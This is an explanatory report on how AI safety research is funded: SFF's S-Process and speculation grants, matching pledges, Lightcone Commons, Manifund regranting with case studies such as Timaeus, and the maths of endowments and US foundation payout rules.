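Many of these grants were too small to do much except admit the group to the round. The median was $40,000, and seven were for $10,000. One of the seven went to The Future Society, a policy organisation, which then received a recommendation of $336,000. A two-person research group could live on $40,000 for perhaps three or four months, less than the length of a round. The speculation grant was therefore a sign to most recipients that more money might follow, and served as emergency funding for only a minority.

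The later recommendation includes the earlier grant. If a group receives *Y* as a speculation grant and the round recommends a total of *Z*, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, *Z* − *Y*).

A group with a $50,000 speculation grant and a recommendation of $200,000 receives another $150,000. If the round's recommendation is only $30,000, the group gets nothing more but keeps its $50,000. However, SFF warns that a poor evaluation can hurt the reputation of both the group and the Speculator.

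### How a Speculator's budget refills

SFF uses "impact futures" to give larger budgets to Speculators who choose well. These are records of past grants that SFF converts into new budget after the next round. The payoff depends on what the evaluators later think of the grant, much as a financial future's payoff depends on a later price.

In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a $200,000 budget and recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant and cuts Alice's budget to $150,000. After the next round, SFF calculates what the grant was worth.

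SFF measures this in "first dollars". It assigns a value of $1 to the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round and measures every other dollar against it. If the Beta Institute's first $50,000 averages 66 cents per dollar on the evaluators' curves, the grant is worth 33,000 first dollars. If Alice is also an evaluator in that round, SFF removes her curves before calculating the grant's value.

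Tallinn next chooses a total settlement budget for all the speculation grants in the round. Three formulas give the result:

- Multiplier = settlement budget ÷ total first-dollar value of all the speculation grants
- Settlement = first-dollar value of this grant × multiplier
- New budget = old budget − grant + settlement

In the example, the multiplier is 3, so the settlement is 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and Alice's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

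At a multiplier of 3, any grant that the evaluators value at more than 33 cents per dollar increases a Speculator's budget. At a multiplier of 1, Alice's grant would leave her with $183,000, and even one valued at 100 cents per dollar could only return her to $200,000. Tallinn therefore decides whether Speculators as a group gain influence, and the formulas only divide that influence among them.

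They also put Speculators in competition. Suppose Tallinn's settlement budget is $3m and the grants are worth 1 million first dollars in total, which gives the multiplier of 3. If the other Speculators had chosen better and the total were 1.5 million, the multiplier would fall to 2 and Alice would end with $216,000 for the same grant.

### The 2025 round

Only a small part of the $34.33m that SFF recommended in 2025 had reached the recipients when it announced the results.

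| Status at the announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payment pending, with no matching condition | $18.42m |
| Matching pledges, payable if the group raises outside money | $8.83m |
| Already paid as speculation grants | $6.15m |
| Awarded as speculation grants, but conditional on matching | $0.88m |
| Awarded as speculation grants, payment pending | $0.05m |

A further $0.59m had gone to seven organisations whose speculation grants turned out larger than their recommendations. That brings the speculation grants to $7.67m and SFF's expected total payout to $34.92m.

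Speculators' judgement can differ widely from the evaluators'. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, received a speculation grant of $95,000. The evaluators then recommended $2.035m, more than 21 times as much. Under the top-up formula, the project was due another $1.94m, of which $500,000 depended on matching. Secure AI Project, a policy group, received $520,000 in advance, but the evaluators recommended only $383,000. It was due nothing more and kept the extra $137,000. More than one Speculator had probably backed it, since $520,000 exceeds a typical Speculator's whole budget.

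The second case isn't clearly a failure, because the evaluators still wanted to give Secure AI Project $383,000, more than most groups on the list received. The Speculators had given about a third more than that. The Speculator behind the AI Futures Project earned nothing for the other $1.94m. The settlement counts only the dollars in the speculation grant, so that grant could be worth at most 95,000 first dollars. A Speculator who expected the evaluators' enthusiasm would have done better to give more.

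The published list can't show how often Speculators make serious mistakes, because it covers only organisations with a recommendation. Any group that received a speculation grant and then nothing from the round would be missing.

### Matching pledges

In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, which are promises to add to the money a group raises elsewhere. Each applicant could choose a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. The rate is the number of dollars SFF's funder pays for each outside dollar. A group with a $100,000 pledge at a rate of 2 has to raise $50,000 to collect the full amount.

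Participation was optional, but the program gave participating applicants a boost because it counted the good that the outside money would do. SFF wanted to encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on SFF.

Twenty-nine groups received pledges totalling $8.83m. To collect all of it, they would have had to raise a combined $15.4m or so. Four groups that chose the lowest rate, 0.25, accounted for $9.1m of that. One of them, FAR.AI, had to raise $2.88m to claim $719,000. It had more than $30m of commitments for the same year, so the condition can't have been much of an obstacle, and the pledge may not have attracted any donor who wouldn't have given anyway.

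Raising money is harder for a small group without a fundraiser on staff. Its director may also be its best researcher, so time spent on donors is taken from research. AI Safety Camp, which runs research programmes for newcomers, had to raise $110,000 by the end of March 2026 to receive a pledge of the same size. MIRI set itself a deadline of the end of 2025 to raise $1.392m.

For twelve of the 29, the speculation grant and the pledge made up the whole recommendation. These groups could expect no new money from the round unless they found other donors. Principles of Intelligence, which supports researchers who draw on other sciences, had a headline figure of $1.014m. This consisted of a $20,000 speculation grant and a $994,000 pledge, so the total was a poor guide to its runway.

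Matching works only if outside donors give because of it. One commenter on the Lightcone Commons launch post, who had taken an SFF matching pledge, thought much of the matching did not bring in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The commenter also pointed out that it would be odd for a Coefficient Giving grant to count as the match for money that Dustin Moskovitz gives through another channel. The group would have met the condition while depending on Moskovitz as much as before.

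### What the settlement rewards

A Speculator's budget grows if evaluators approve of the Speculator's grants a few months later. Nobody checks after five years whether the research worked. This may matter little for projects with quick results, since the evaluators can look at what the group has produced, but long-horizon research will have produced little new by then, so the change in budget mostly depends on whether the evaluators share the Speculator's opinion.

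Of the nine evaluators in 2025 who let SFF publish their names, five are also on its public list of Speculators: Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár. Removing a person's own curves from the settlement stops Speculators from scoring their own grants, but they still have the advantage of knowing what their colleagues tend to like. The commenter who helps to run the process says Speculators choose their grants before they know who the evaluators will be. In a field this small, though, they can make a good guess.

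The formulas also favour small grants. Because the curves never rise, a group's first $20,000 is worth at least as much per dollar as its next $180,000. A Speculator who spreads $200,000 over ten groups will usually score better than one who gives it all to a single group of the same quality. This may partly explain why the median grant was only $40,000, though the need to give applicants entry to the S-Process explains it at least as well. A theory group that needs two years of secure funding is asking Speculators for the kind of grant that the settlement rewards least.

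A bad grant shrinks a Speculator's budget, but turning down an excellent project does not, because a project that every Speculator rejects leaves no impact future to settle. Such a project also probably never reaches the evaluators, even though one of them might have rated it highly. The S-Process protects unpopular ideas once they are in the round, but they have to impress a Speculator first.

The current system has a fair defence. Speculators can't pocket their budgets, so all they stand to gain is more influence, and SFF tells them they may spend some or all of their budgets on projects the evaluators are unlikely to value. Forty people with different tastes also let through a wider range of projects than a single programme officer would. Settling grants after five years would have a serious drawback, since a Speculator who spent $400,000 in the first year wouldn't learn until the sixth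 how much budget came back. SFF could settle half of each grant at the next round and the rest years later, which would keep money moving while giving some weight to results. The current rules have no such second stage, but most grantmakers, including regrantors, have no formal check on their choices at all.

Evaluators can support long-term work more directly. If one of them believes in a ten-year project and Tallinn trusts that person with enough money, the project can get a large grant before it has any results. A Speculator who predicts this correctly gains budget by backing the project. The settlement therefore rewards long-term bets about as much as the evaluators SFF recruits favor them. SFF has repeatedly funded mathematical theory groups.

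### Criticism from inside the process

The most detailed complaints come from people who have worked within the S-Process. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators in 2026 faced more than 200 applications, even after a first filter, and that SFF expected them to spend about 30 hours. That allows about nine minutes per application if no time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz has often spent far longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. He thinks the required procedures made the shortage worse by having evaluators return to every application several times to little purpose.

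Mowshowitz also has doubts about requiring evaluators to express the value of a dollar as one number, when that number reflects several conflicting considerations. He sees no way to avoid this without making the system even more complicated. He is still positive about SFF overall. He thought that better software and AI tools were already helping, and that the projects on offer in 2026 were good enough to deserve far more money than the round had.

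Oliver Habryka, who helped design the S-Process and now runs Lightcone Commons, objects mainly to its compulsory parts. In *Lightcone Commons*, he wrote that he would drop the speculation grant requirement, the special treatment of matching, the separate tracks, the required meetings and the rule that every evaluator must look at every application. Habryka has financial interests here. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, received a recommendation of $1.311m in SFF's 2025 round, and it now charges fees on a platform that could draw donors away from SFF.

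A commenter who helps to organise SFF's rounds disputed some of this, saying that evaluators have to skim every application but not assess each one fully, and that they can still choose to consider one that has no speculation grant. The commenter also said that what Habryka had described as a compulsory rubric for working with AI tools was probably an optional checklist of ways evaluators could improve their notes. Habryka corrected the post on both points. He still would not tell applicants that a speculation grant was optional in any meaningful sense, and the figure of 82 out of 88 supports his view.

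The *Opinionated Review* rates SFF highly and considers it the funder of most of the work that looks really useful, but finds the application too heavy for an individual researcher who needs a small sum. The praise deserves a little caution because some of the funders under review have given money to projects the reviewer helped. The organiser replied that about four individuals had won funding in the round and that speculation grants already offered the quicker judgement the reviewer wanted. The reviewer agreed that these grants were a great addition, but pointed out that people who want only a speculation grant must still complete the long form, which evaluators must still consider. A request for $20,000 can therefore take applicants and evaluators as much time as a request for $500,000.

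### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Commons keeps the central idea of the S-Process and drops much of the rest. According to its *Apply for funding*, applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money, and who is involved, and they provide logistical details. They can keep editing their answers after submitting them. Individuals and companies can apply as well as charities, and the platform provides fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable.

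Applicants don't need a speculation grant, and evaluators can recommend a group that never applied. Evaluators can also ignore applications outside their own field, which saves time but gives applicants less assurance of a careful reading. The platform's staff read each application first and rate it from one to five stars, and an evaluator with hundreds to choose from may well start with the highest rated. A commenter asked Habryka whether the staff would in effect be pre-evaluators. The question matters because a low staff rating could hurt an unknown group's chances, as the lack of a speculation grant does at SFF.

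The platform also brings in more funders. Each one ranks projects, evaluators or both, and funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $4m and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1m and would give up to $150,000. They pay $80,000 and $20,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The rule is meant to stop donors from holding back in the hope that somebody else will pay first.

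Funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with discounts for large donors. On $20m of grants, the fee would be $1m before discounts, with $400,000 going to the evaluators and $600,000 to the platform. An evaluator who directs $5m earns $100,000. That should attract capable people and give them a reason to spend more than nine minutes on an application. But because evaluators earn nothing unless funders trust them, they also have a reason to recommend grants that funders already favor. Like SFF's Speculators, they are rewarded long before anyone knows whether the research succeeded.

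The first round closed on 23 August 2026, with decisions due two months later, and Habryka plans a new round every three months. When a commenter complained that applicants could wait up to five months, he replied that the average wait would be closer to two months after the first round. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average to two or three weeks. Lightcone's timetable is much faster than SFF's six to eight months, but it is still mostly a plan, whereas SFF has run rounds for years.

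More frequent rounds don't make the money more certain. Funders commit nothing in advance and can leave any time before they lock in their final amounts. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars those who don't from future rounds. A group that wins a grant in January can be fairly confident of receiving it, but doesn't know how much money will be available in the April round.

"Direct grantors", who resemble Speculators, handle urgent cases. A funder gives them a budget, and they can make grants from it immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allots to the project goes back to the grantor's budget. The project receives the rest, as under SFF's top-up formula.

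A successful $10,000 grant restores $10,000 to a grantor's budget, whereas SFF's multiplier could have turned a Speculator's $10,000 into $20,000 or more. Lightcone encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices prove excellent and to refund part of any grant that narrowly missed, but funders decide whether to do either. Because rounds are quarterly, a grantor can also use the same money up to four times a year, which is very useful for bridging short gaps. However, a grantor who puts $100,000 into a ten-year theory project gets the money back only if someone also wants to fund the project in the next round, when it will be three months old.

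## Regranting programmes

Regrantors, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, decide alone how to give away somebody else's money. Unlike the Speculators' grants, theirs are not scored by a formula afterwards. Regrantors usually answer only to the donor or organisation that supplied the budget, which can increase it or decline to renew it.

### The FTX design

Manifund credits the regranting model to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) set out the rules for a first group of 21 regrantors. They had about six months to use their budgets, after which any unspent money expired. Regrantors found the projects, dealt with the applicants and judged the quality of the work. The fund's staff checked mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law. Staff were also less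 willing to approve grants to groups that other effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted to find new groups.

By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund reported that staff usually approved grants within 72 hours and spent less than half as much time per dollar as they did on an open call for applications (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The fund paid regrantors for their work, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects itself.

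Regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31m, of which 11 grants accounted for $23m. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Staff thought they would not have known about most of the projects otherwise, yet they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The regrantors therefore seem to have helped more by finding projects than by backing ideas that staff would have rejected. FTX collapsed that November.

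### How a Manifund grant reaches a researcher

Manifund launched its own programme in 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2m, most of it from one anonymous donor. It kept the personal budgets and quick approvals, but published every grant with the regrantor's name and reasons. Its first regrantors were volunteers.

Donors to Manifund can choose a particular regrantor to give away their money or let Manifund choose the regrantors. Manifund asks for an extra 5% towards its running costs, so a donor who wants a regrantor to give away $100,000 pays $105,000 to the US charity behind the website.

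The regrantor then meets a researcher who needs $10,000. The researcher posts a proposal on the site, describing the work, the budget and any other funding. The regrantor commits the money, leaving $90,000 in their regranting budget, and publicly explains why. Other regrantors and members of the public can add to the grant.

Manifund's staff check that a grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. If they approve it, the money goes into the researcher's Manifund account, and the researcher withdraws it to a bank. According to Manifund (2025), an urgent grant can go from recommendation to bank account in less than a week. The researcher doesn't need a registered organisation because Manifund acts as the fiscal host.

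### Many small grants and a few large ones

Since 2023, Manifund's 22 regrantors have given about $5.1m in 331 grants to 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,400, but the average project has received about $25,400 because several regrantors often support the same one.

Manifund lists all 146 grants in its 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The table groups them by size, using the dashboard's rounded amounts.

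| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 54 | $93,000 | 5% |
| $5,000–9,999 | 28 | $164,000 | 8% |
| $10,000–19,999 | 36 | $394,000 | 20% |
| $20,000–49,999 | 18 | $487,000 | 25% |
| $50,000 or more | 10 | $845,000 | 43% |

The median grant was about $6,500. In a 2023 discussion, Manifund's side estimated that $10,000 covers one to two months of salary after tax. By that estimate, the median grant pays one person for three to six weeks. Many grants were not meant to cover a salary. One of $600 helped someone present a poster in Tokyo, and another of $2,000 went towards travel to a conference in New Zealand.

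Two organisations received a quarter of the money. Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, and Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from four. Manifund advises regrantors to favour small groups that larger funders haven't noticed. Lightcone does not fit that description well, since SFF recommended $1.311m for it in 2025, but two of its regrantors replied that it struggles to get money from the usual funders.

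The programme also depends on a few active people. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Joel Becker, then at the testing organisation METR, together directed about $800,000, or 40% of the total. Three of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025 don't appear in the cycle's list of grants.

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, which began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at abrupt changes called phase transitions. The team wanted to use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that draws on algebraic geometry. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave the project $143,200.

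Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and supplied most of the money, had previously mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, presents this as the ideal use of regranting, because Hubinger knew things about the team that an outside donor could not. The first grant was also meant only to test whether the research direction was viable. Six months is enough to find that out, even if the full research programme needs many years.

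Timaeus received $455,000 from SFF that autumn, more from SFF and Manifund in 2024, and grants of $2m and $1.5m from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 it announced a merger with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. The new organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, plans to have 40–80 staff within two years and to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment.

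Coefficient gave Resolution $160m, its largest AI safety grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108m and a further $52m that depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came only six weeks after the first conversation.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these gifts as if they were investments in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant and compares that sum with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

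- Timaeus's share in 2026 = 20% × $160m = $32m
- Growth = $32m ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53
- Value of the regrantors' stake = 53 × $143,000 ≈ $7.6m

That is more than the $5.2m that Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date. The calculation treats all of a year's donations as a single funding round and assumes that donors buy the same share of "impact equity" each year.

Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

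| Version | Growth | Value of the 2023 stake |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53-fold | $7.6m |
| Half of the grant credited to Timaeus | 133-fold | $19.1m |
| One-tenth credited to Timaeus | 27-fold | $3.8m |
| Only the $108m base counted | 36-fold | $5.2m |
| Later donors dilute the early stake | 27-fold | $3.9m |

Manifund thought 50% was plausible because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus, but chose 20% to be cautious. Even 20% may be too high, because Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK institute.

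The last row adjusts for dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If donors had bought a new 20% stake in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept only 51% of their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Manifund's figure holds only if the later equity came from the founders' share instead.

A more basic problem is that the $160m is money Coefficient is spending in the hope of useful research, not a return. The regrantors can't recover any money from Resolution, whereas a startup investor can sell shares that have risen in value. Manifund's growth figure would still be 53 even if all of Resolution's research bets failed, which Resolution says is possible.

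Manifund also picked Timaeus after seeing how well it had done. Comparing the result with the whole regranting budget partly answers this objection, because that budget includes the money spent on less successful grants. Donors who hope for rare, large successes should expect one project to account for most of the value. But one success can't show whether the regrantors were skilled or lucky, especially when later funders' enthusiasm is the measure of success.

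The regrants might also have made little difference. Timaeus had already applied to SFF, and Richardson thinks it would probably have received its later funding anyway. If there was an 80% chance of this, only a fifth of the supposed $7.6m, or about $1.5m, would be due to the regrants, plus the value of the earlier start. Hoogland says the money let the team start months sooner and is "pretty sure" that the public endorsements helped with SFF. Hoogland isn't neutral, having benefited from the regrants, but was in a good position to know how soon the work could have started.

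### The case for regranting

Manifund has a good case even without the 53-fold return. A professional grantmaker has limited time and contacts. Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. A programme can also add ten part-time regrantors much more easily than a foundation can hire and manage ten staff.

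The most persuasive examples are small grants. In October 2023, Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was about to start applying for jobs, to fund five weeks of research instead. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m and has studied the possible welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A foundation could easily spend thousands of dollars of staff time deciding on a $7,200 grant, so it is sensible to let a friend with a regranting budget make it.

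Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, through Manifund in 2023. It started as an idea for a game and became a set of tools that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use to examine the inside of neural networks. Nobody could have predicted this from the proposal, and in such cases regrantors are betting on people more than on plans.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, is a weaker example. Three regrantors gave it $335,000 in 2023, but it had already raised $2m from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund acknowledges that this makes the grant less exciting.

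When several funders like a project, each may wait for another to pay first, and a regrantor can end the wait by funding it. Manifund calls this problem "funder chicken" and wants grantmakers to compete for early opportunities, as startup investors do. One of its editors remembers the same problem among regrantors considering Timaeus and Apollo, so giving regrantors their own budgets doesn't always solve it.

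### Regrants that went less well

Manifund deserves credit for publishing some criticism of its own grants. Richardson named three grants, worth $550,000 in total, that seemed a poor fit for the programme.

| Regrant | Amount | Richardson's main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, for a new benchmark | $200,000 | Confidential plans, a well-funded recipient, and a risk of speeding up AI development |
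| Dan Hendrycks to the Center for AI Safety, for a publication | $250,000 | Hendrycks directs the organisation |
| Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a policy group | $100,000 | Fast growth under inexperienced leaders |

Hendrycks objected that the publication AI Frontiers had existed for only a couple of weeks when Manifund reviewed it. Gleave still supported the SaferAI grant, arguing that the group had made unusual progress in Europe and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. Richardson stressed that all three organisations did good work.

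These are disagreements about whether the grants suited regranting, not examples of failed research. Neither Richardson's review nor Manifund's 2026 list of successes describes a funded project that produced nothing useful, but there are probably some among the 201 projects, many of which were speculative. An outsider could use the public proposals and reasons to look for them, but would have to compare each plan with its results.

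Of Richardson's favourite grants, the closest to a disappointment was Gavin Leech's update of a survey of AI safety research. Leech asked for $8,000–17,000, and two regrantors quickly provided $9,000. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff read about the project in a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. The new survey came out in December 2024 but got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and a planned report for policymakers never appeared. Leech put the spare money towards the next edition. Richardson still thought the grant was worthwhile, although Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less positive.

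### Other fast grants in 2026

Several other programmes made small grants quickly in 2026. The figures for BlueDot run to 1 November.

| Programme | Grants | Average grant | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrants, 2025 cycle | 146, worth $2.0m | $13,600 | Under a week if urgent |
| grantmaking.ai | 33, worth $1m | $30,300 | One round, closed in July |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 1,181, worth $3.5m | $3,000 | 5 days on average |
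| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | 95, worth $5.7m | $59,500 | 12 days on average |
| Falcon Fund | 5 by late September, worth $140,000 | $28,000 | About a week |

grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, received 581 applications and funded fewer than 6% of them. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Funding those as well would have cost about $1.8m at the average grant size. The shortage of money clearly mattered, not just a shortage of promising applicants. The organisers had announced no second round by November.

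The initial reviewers, Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch, were all Manifund regrantors, so applicants did not get a new set of judges. An open form still helps people who have never met a regrantor, because it lets them submit their work to one.

BlueDot is much more likely to answer quickly. The application for a Rapid Grant takes about 15 minutes, but the average award would cover only about one to three weeks of salary. A Career Transition Grant is more useful to someone trying to enter the field, because the average award would support one person for roughly six months to a year. BlueDot also offers Seed Grants of $20,000–200,000 to new projects and organisations, with decisions in about four weeks. In September 2026, it took over Coefficient's funding for career changes, supported by a grant from Coefficient, so a rejected applicant now has one fewer separate funder to try.

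The Falcon Fund, which Abramovitch also leads, will suit few AI safety groups. Manifund's *Falcon Fund* describes it as an animal welfare fund with a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals.

In a more unusual scheme, Leo Gao announced grants for ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund. Manifund reports that Gao shared the plan and launched the programme on the same day, and had already made ten grants of $10,000. Manifund later called it a pilot for regrantors at AI companies who supply some of the money themselves.

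### Friends, employers and conflicts of interest

Regrantors often fund people they know. That gives them information that a committee lacks, but it makes it harder for good researchers outside their networks to get funding. When Manifund launched in 2023, a commenter argued that regrantors would discover less if they all had similar contacts, and worried about the lack of people from Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. One regrantor replied that living in Latin America had almost no effect on their choices, and that a group's range of knowledge matters more than where its members live. Weinberg agreed that geography mattered and was disappointed that the group didn't even have much British representation.

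The range has since widened a little. The 2025 cycle included $150,000 for a research group in Sydney and $5,000 for Safe AI Germany. Manifund's published list of people it would like as regrantors in 2026 still has only one person under "people with interesting networks", and they work at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Manifund (2026) admits that the list needs more people from other fields and countries.

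Personal connections also caused an argument about Manifund itself. In 2023 it gave a $50,000 budget to its engineer, Weinberg, who was married to its founder, Austin Chen, and had never been a grantmaker. An anonymous commenter suggested that this looked corrupt. Chen replied that they both needed to make grants to learn how to improve the website, and that Manifund had told its main donor in advance. Weinberg accepted that the arrangement looked bad. She and three others later funded Timaeus. Her grant supports Manifund's view that inexperienced people can make good grants, but it doesn't resolve the conflict of interest.

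Publishing each grant helps because other people can see who gave the money and ask about their connection to the recipient, but Manifund doesn't forbid regrantors from funding their own projects. Richardson would keep allowing this but apply extra scepticism, which seems too weak for the largest cases. If Hendrycks's $250,000 grant had needed the support of a second, unconnected regrantor, the publication could still have received the money, and donors would have had better evidence that it deserved the grant.

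Another concern is that some regrantors work for AI companies that applicants may want to criticise. Nanda at DeepMind and Ethan Perez at Anthropic directed about 28% of the money in the 2025 cycle. Their employers didn't supply this money and couldn't withdraw it, but a group planning to publish damaging findings about DeepMind might still hesitate to ask a DeepMind employee for support. Manifund values company researchers for their technical knowledge and tries to include people from competing companies, so the group could ask a regrantor at a rival instead.

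In 2026, Manifund began asking some AI company employees to finance part of their own regranting budgets. It also invites anyone with at least $50,000 to give that year to become a self-funded regrantor. Regrantors who spend their own money have a strong reason to choose carefully, but the programme will depend more on the wealth of AI company staff and less on donors with no stake in those companies.

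### After the first grant

A regrantor has no duty to fund a project twice, and one who wants to may have no money left. By the end of June 2026, regrantors had spent $2.0m of the 2025 cycle's $2.1m budget, and Manifund needed new donations. With $2m, it could give 10–15 regrantors $100,000 each, and with $5m it hoped to support about 35 people.

Some projects receive repeated support. Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, four grants totalling $72,000 between July and December 2025, but could have stopped after any of them. One commenter on the 2023 launch thought much of the value in grantmaking came from relationships lasting three to ten years or more, which a regrantor with an annual budget can't promise.

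Manifund thinks larger funders should take over supporting its grantees. This has worked well for its best-known ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had a budget of $35,000 a year before Becker and Hubinger gave it about $38,000. Coefficient and Macroscopic later funded it, and it now has five full-time staff. Neuronpedia later received money from SFF, AISTOF and the Long-Term Future Fund. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who received $25,000 in 2023, instead joined the UK AI Security Institute, where he now leads work on model transparency.

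Even successful projects can be short of money for years. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* (2024), Timaeus asked for funding to extend its runway from six months to about a year. It had raised almost $600,000 in 2023 and had promising early results, yet its staff still couldn't count on being employed a year later. Resolution has far more money, but Coefficient is its only funder for now. Resolution plans to use a small part of the grant for regrants of its own.

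Researchers on a new project have to look for their next funder almost as soon as the first regrant arrives. By Manifund's estimate of living costs, a $40,000 regrant supports one researcher for four to eight months, while a round of SFF's S-Process takes six to eight months.

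## Endowments and the foundations that have them

A group that lived on the returns from its own capital would not have to look for a new funder every few months. Few of AI safety's large funders fit the label "endowed foundation", so their grants may be less secure than the label suggests. The biggest plans to give away its capital, and the richest holds nearly all its wealth in the stock of one AI company.

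### Four kinds of support

A research institute with its own endowment controls its capital, so its researchers keep their jobs as long as the investments hold their value and the board still wants the research.

An endowed foundation preserves its capital so that it can keep operating, and its grantees have no claim on that capital. Even a foundation that has existed for fifty years can decline to renew a two-year grant. A grantee can count on the money promised in its grant, and can expect the foundation to still exist when the grantee reapplies.

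A spend-down funder may close while its grantees still need support. A foundation whose wealth is stock in one company may be rich on paper, but its future grants depend on that company's share price and on how easily the foundation can sell its shares.

### What $30m can pay for

A research group that costs $1.2m a year is small by current standards. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gave a baseline 2026 budget of $4.1m for the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, or $317,000 each. At that cost, $1.2m supports fewer than four people.

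With a payout rate of 4%, the endowment this group needs is

annual cost ÷ payout rate = $1.2m ÷ 0.04 = $30m.

If the investments also earn 4% after inflation, the endowment keeps its purchasing power and can pay for the group indefinitely.

A spend-down funder could instead use up the $30m over ten years. To find the yearly payment *A*, start with what each future payment costs today. At a 4% return, a payment due in *t* years costs *A* ÷ 1.04^*t* now, because the money grows in the meantime. The costs of all ten payments have to add up to $30m:

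- $30m = *A*/1.04 + *A*/1.04² + … + *A*/1.04¹⁰
- $30m = *A* × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 = 8.11 × *A*
- *A* = $30m ÷ 8.11 ≈ $3.7m a year

That would support three groups of this size, but nothing would be left for any of them after ten years.

The same formula shows how much capital one group needs for a fixed period.

| How long the group receives $1.2m a year | Capital needed at the start |
|---|---|
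| 5 years | $5.3m |
| 10 years | $9.7m |
| 20 years | $16.3m |
| 30 years | $20.8m |
| Indefinitely | $30m |

About two-thirds of the $30m therefore pays for work after the tenth year. A funder can support a ten-year project to completion for less than $10m.

Investment returns vary from year to year. If the endowment fell by 30% in its first year, to $21m, a 4% payout would drop from $1.2m to $840,000. The group would have to cut its budget by 30%, and the investments would need to rise by 43% to recover. If the group kept spending $1.2m a year, it would be withdrawing 5.7% of the reduced endowment. Even with steady 4% returns from then on, the money would run out in just over 30 years.

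Many endowments soften such cuts by basing their spending on the average value over three years. If the value stayed at $21m, the group's budget would fall to $1.08m, then $960,000, then $840,000, which would give the group some time to find other income. A ten-year spend-down fund that suffered the same fall at the start could pay $2.6m a year instead of $3.7m, or keep paying $3.7m for about six and a half years.

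Rising costs are a less obvious threat. If the group's costs grow by *g* a year faster than inflation, it needs

first year's cost ÷ (real return − *g*).

If costs grow at 2%, the endowment needed is $1.2m ÷ 0.02, or $60m. At 4% growth, no endowment is large enough. AI safety groups compete for staff with companies that pay very well, and many of these groups want more compute each year. An endowment of $30m might fund a theory group for decades but leave an experimental group unable to afford useful experiments.

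### What US law requires

Section 4942 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires private foundations (charities that lack broad public support) that mainly make grants to distribute roughly 5% of the average value of their investments each year. They have until the end of the following year to distribute each year's amount. Both grants and the reasonable costs of running the grant programme count toward it. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it still doesn't pay out the money.

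When calculating its required payout, the foundation can normally leave out 1.5% of its assets as working cash. For a $30m foundation, the payout is 5% × 98.5% × $30m, or about $1.48m a year. Section 4940 adds a tax of 1.39% on net investment income, which includes interest, dividends and profits from selling investments. If the $30m earned 6.5% before inflation, all received as taxable income, the foundation would owe about $27,000, which it could subtract from the $1.48m.

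The tax therefore makes little difference, and the payout rule matters more. A foundation that earns 4% after inflation and distributes about 5% loses roughly 1% of its purchasing power each year, or about a quarter over 30 years. The law lets a foundation spend much faster than this and doesn't require any grant to last more than a year.

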